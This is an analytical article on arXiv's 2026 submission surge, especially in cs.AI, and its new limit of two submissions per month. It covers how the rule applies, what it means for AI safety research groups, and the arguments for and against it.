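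Submissions grew by about 10% a year from 2016 to 2024 and by about 40% a year over the next two years. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets, or more than one for every five papers.

cs.AI grew much faster than the rest of arXiv. Its submissions rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while those in other categories roughly doubled, according to 闻乐. In his report for 404 Media, Gault (2026) attributed the sixfold increase to computer science as a whole, which can't be right. If computer science had received even a third of arXiv's submissions in September 2024, six times that number would exceed the total for all subjects in September 2026.

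If computer science received half of arXiv's submissions in September, its roughly 100 moderators had about 200 papers each to moderate, or nine or ten per working day. With a 40% share, each would have had about 160 that month, and with 60%, about 240.

An average of nine or ten papers a day is in line with arXiv's own description of the job, which mentions about 10, and Singh reports that moderators used to skim 10 to 15 abstracts. But this average is for the whole section and understates the pressure on cs.AI. Unless arXiv recruited many more moderators for that category, each had several times as many papers as in 2024. AI-written papers also take longer to judge.

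### Two submissions a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv began limiting everyone to two new submissions per calendar month. Moderators had previously restricted unusually prolific submitters at their discretion. A rule in force since 2024 still allows no more than three active submissions at once, meaning papers waiting for an announcement or a decision.

arXiv worded the limit in its moderation policy as applying to what each author may submit, which could seem to include co-authors. It does not. 闻乐, who went through the questions and answers published with the announcement, explains that if a paper has five authors, only the one who uploads it uses up a submission. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) read the rule in the same way. arXiv advises co-authors to agree on who will submit.

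| Situation | Effect on the monthly limit |
|---|---|
| arXiv declines the paper | It still counts |
| The submitter deletes it before announcement | It doesn't count |
| It stays on hold into the next month | It counts only in the month of submission, but remains active |
| The two papers are in different categories | Both count towards the same limit |
| A co-author uploads the paper | It counts only for that co-author |
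| The submitter replaces a paper that is already public | It doesn't count, but after version 5 only one replacement a week is allowed |

The astronomer telescoper (2026) noticed that the announcement did not seem to cover replacements. arXiv's moderation policy limits "new submissions" and has a separate rule for replacements.

Declined papers count toward the monthly limit because moderators have already spent time on them. But a submitter can delete a paper that has been on hold for a week and get the submission back, even though moderators may have spent just as long on it. If the rule is read literally, authors who expect a refusal have a reason to withdraw first.

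The limit on active submissions rarely matters to someone whose papers appear quickly, but it matters more in a slow category. An author with two cs.CY papers submitted in October and still on hold in November can submit only one more until arXiv announces or declines one of them.

### What a ten-person safety group can post

Under the actual rule, a group of ten can submit 20 papers a month if every member is able to submit. If the limit had applied to every author, the number would have depended on how many members signed each paper:

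| Group members on each paper | Limit per submitter (the actual rule) | Limit per author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 |
| 10 | 20 | 2 |

Few groups of ten write close to 20 papers a month, so the actual rule is unlikely to limit most of them. But a group that has always had one person upload its papers can submit only two a month until other members, who also need endorsement for computer science, start submitting. With three endorsed members, the group can submit six.

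Releasing many papers at once takes more planning. Suppose 12 fellows in a safety training programme finish their papers in the same week. If each fellow uploads their own paper, the limit doesn't affect them, but first-time submitters must find an endorser. If two staff members upload all 12, the last papers won't go out until the third month. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines and advises authors to plan ahead.

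A submitter can fit more papers into a few days around the end of a month. Two papers submitted on the morning of Monday 30 November could be public that evening, and the same person could submit two more on Tuesday 1 December. If moderators had put the first two on hold, the person could submit only one of the new papers.

### Safety papers in the fastest-growing category

Safety papers submitted to cs.AI go to the same moderators as the other papers in the sixfold increase. So far this does not seem to have slowed most accepted papers, since the typical wait in cs.AI was still one working day in the July analysis. But when moderators want to look at a paper more closely, they now have many more submissions to handle at the same time. Some authors could avoid the cs.AI queue by choosing a category that suits their work better, such as cs.LG for a paper on interpretability.

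Boboris also complained in the announcement about "thin papers of narrow scope" and "salami papers", in which authors split one study across several papers. Safety evaluations can resemble both. A group that runs the same tests on every new model might produce a short paper each time, with similar methods and a few new numbers. The group could instead add each set of results to the existing paper as a new version, which would not count toward the monthly limit, though the paper would keep its original identifier and date. A separate paper makes more sense if the new results change the conclusions.

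The limit also discourages submissions that moderators might decline. An independent researcher with two experimental papers and a conceptual essay, for example, will probably put off the essay, because it could use up one of the month's two submissions and still be declined. Conceptual work on AI safety already had more trouble with moderators than experimental work did, and the limit gives researchers another reason to leave it on a forum.

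### The argument over the limit

Avasthi (2026), an advocate of open science, made the most detailed case against the limit. She argued that arXiv had tied how much science people can share to how much time its volunteers have. AI tools now let some researchers go from a question to a result in days, and the limit would hold back those who work fastest. It would also affect laboratories that finish three papers at the same time and students posting the chapters of a thesis.

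She thought the limit would mostly miss the people causing the problem. Dietterich had blamed "a relatively small proportion of authors", but arXiv restricted everyone, including people in categories that had grown far less than cs.AI. A paper mill can get around the limit by using a different submitter for each batch. telescoper predicted that large scientific collaborations would do the same.

The first argument is overstated, because arXiv has not capped its total output. A productive group can divide submissions among its members, and the number of papers can keep growing as more people submit. The argument applies best to people who work alone. An independent safety researcher who uses AI agents to run experiments might finish four solid papers in a month and have no co-author to upload any of them.

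Her second argument is stronger, but its force depends on how the heaviest submitters behave. Suppose that 250 people had each submitted ten poor papers in September, and that each poor paper took moderators 20 minutes while every other paper took one. The 2,500 poor papers would have made up only 6% of submissions but 57% of moderators' time. Limiting those people to two papers each would reduce total submissions by 5% and moderation time by about 45%. At the growth rate of the past two years, submissions would return to their old level within two months, but moderation would still take far less time than before. If the same people used 1,250 accounts instead, the limit would save no time. But each new account would need an endorsement, so the January rule makes this evasion harder.

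Avasthi wanted arXiv to use AI for screening instead. Papers linked to their data, code and records of what AI tools did would move quickly, while software checked whether the statistics could be reproduced and the methods supported the claims. This could suit many machine learning experiments, but it would work less well for philosophical arguments about AI or treaty proposals, which have no data to attach. Researchers who test whether a model can help build weapons may also have good reasons not to publish their prompts and results. Such work would wait longer unless arXiv made an exception for it.

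Avasthi also objected that arXiv wanted only complete and polished papers, since preprints are useful partly for sharing unfinished work or negative results. This applies to safety research, where reporting a failed attempt to reproduce a method for detecting deception could save other groups months of work. But arXiv had asked for complete work long before the limit. The limit doesn't stop anyone from posting a negative result, though it does make researchers with several small results more likely to combine them.

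arXiv's reply to such criticism is that the limit is a "stopgap". Boboris wrote that it would give arXiv time to improve its moderation tools and to work out how many papers an author who uses AI can reasonably submit. This is a fair defence of a temporary measure, especially now that arXiv has new funding for the technical work. But, as Avasthi pointed out, arXiv gave no conditions for lifting the limit, only a promise to monitor and adjust it. It could set a target for the share of submissions on hold for more than two weeks, which was 0.5% in 2020, and relax the limit once it met that target.

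In October, the limit's first month, arXiv received 4% more submissions than in September. If arXiv enforced the limit fully, at least 21,076 different people must have submitted papers. Much of the demand therefore comes from people who post only one or two papers a month, whom the limit does not affect. The total does not show whether the quality of submissions improved or moderators had more time for each paper. Some prolific authors told Times Higher Education that there were good explanations for their output. By early December, arXiv had announced no change to the limit.
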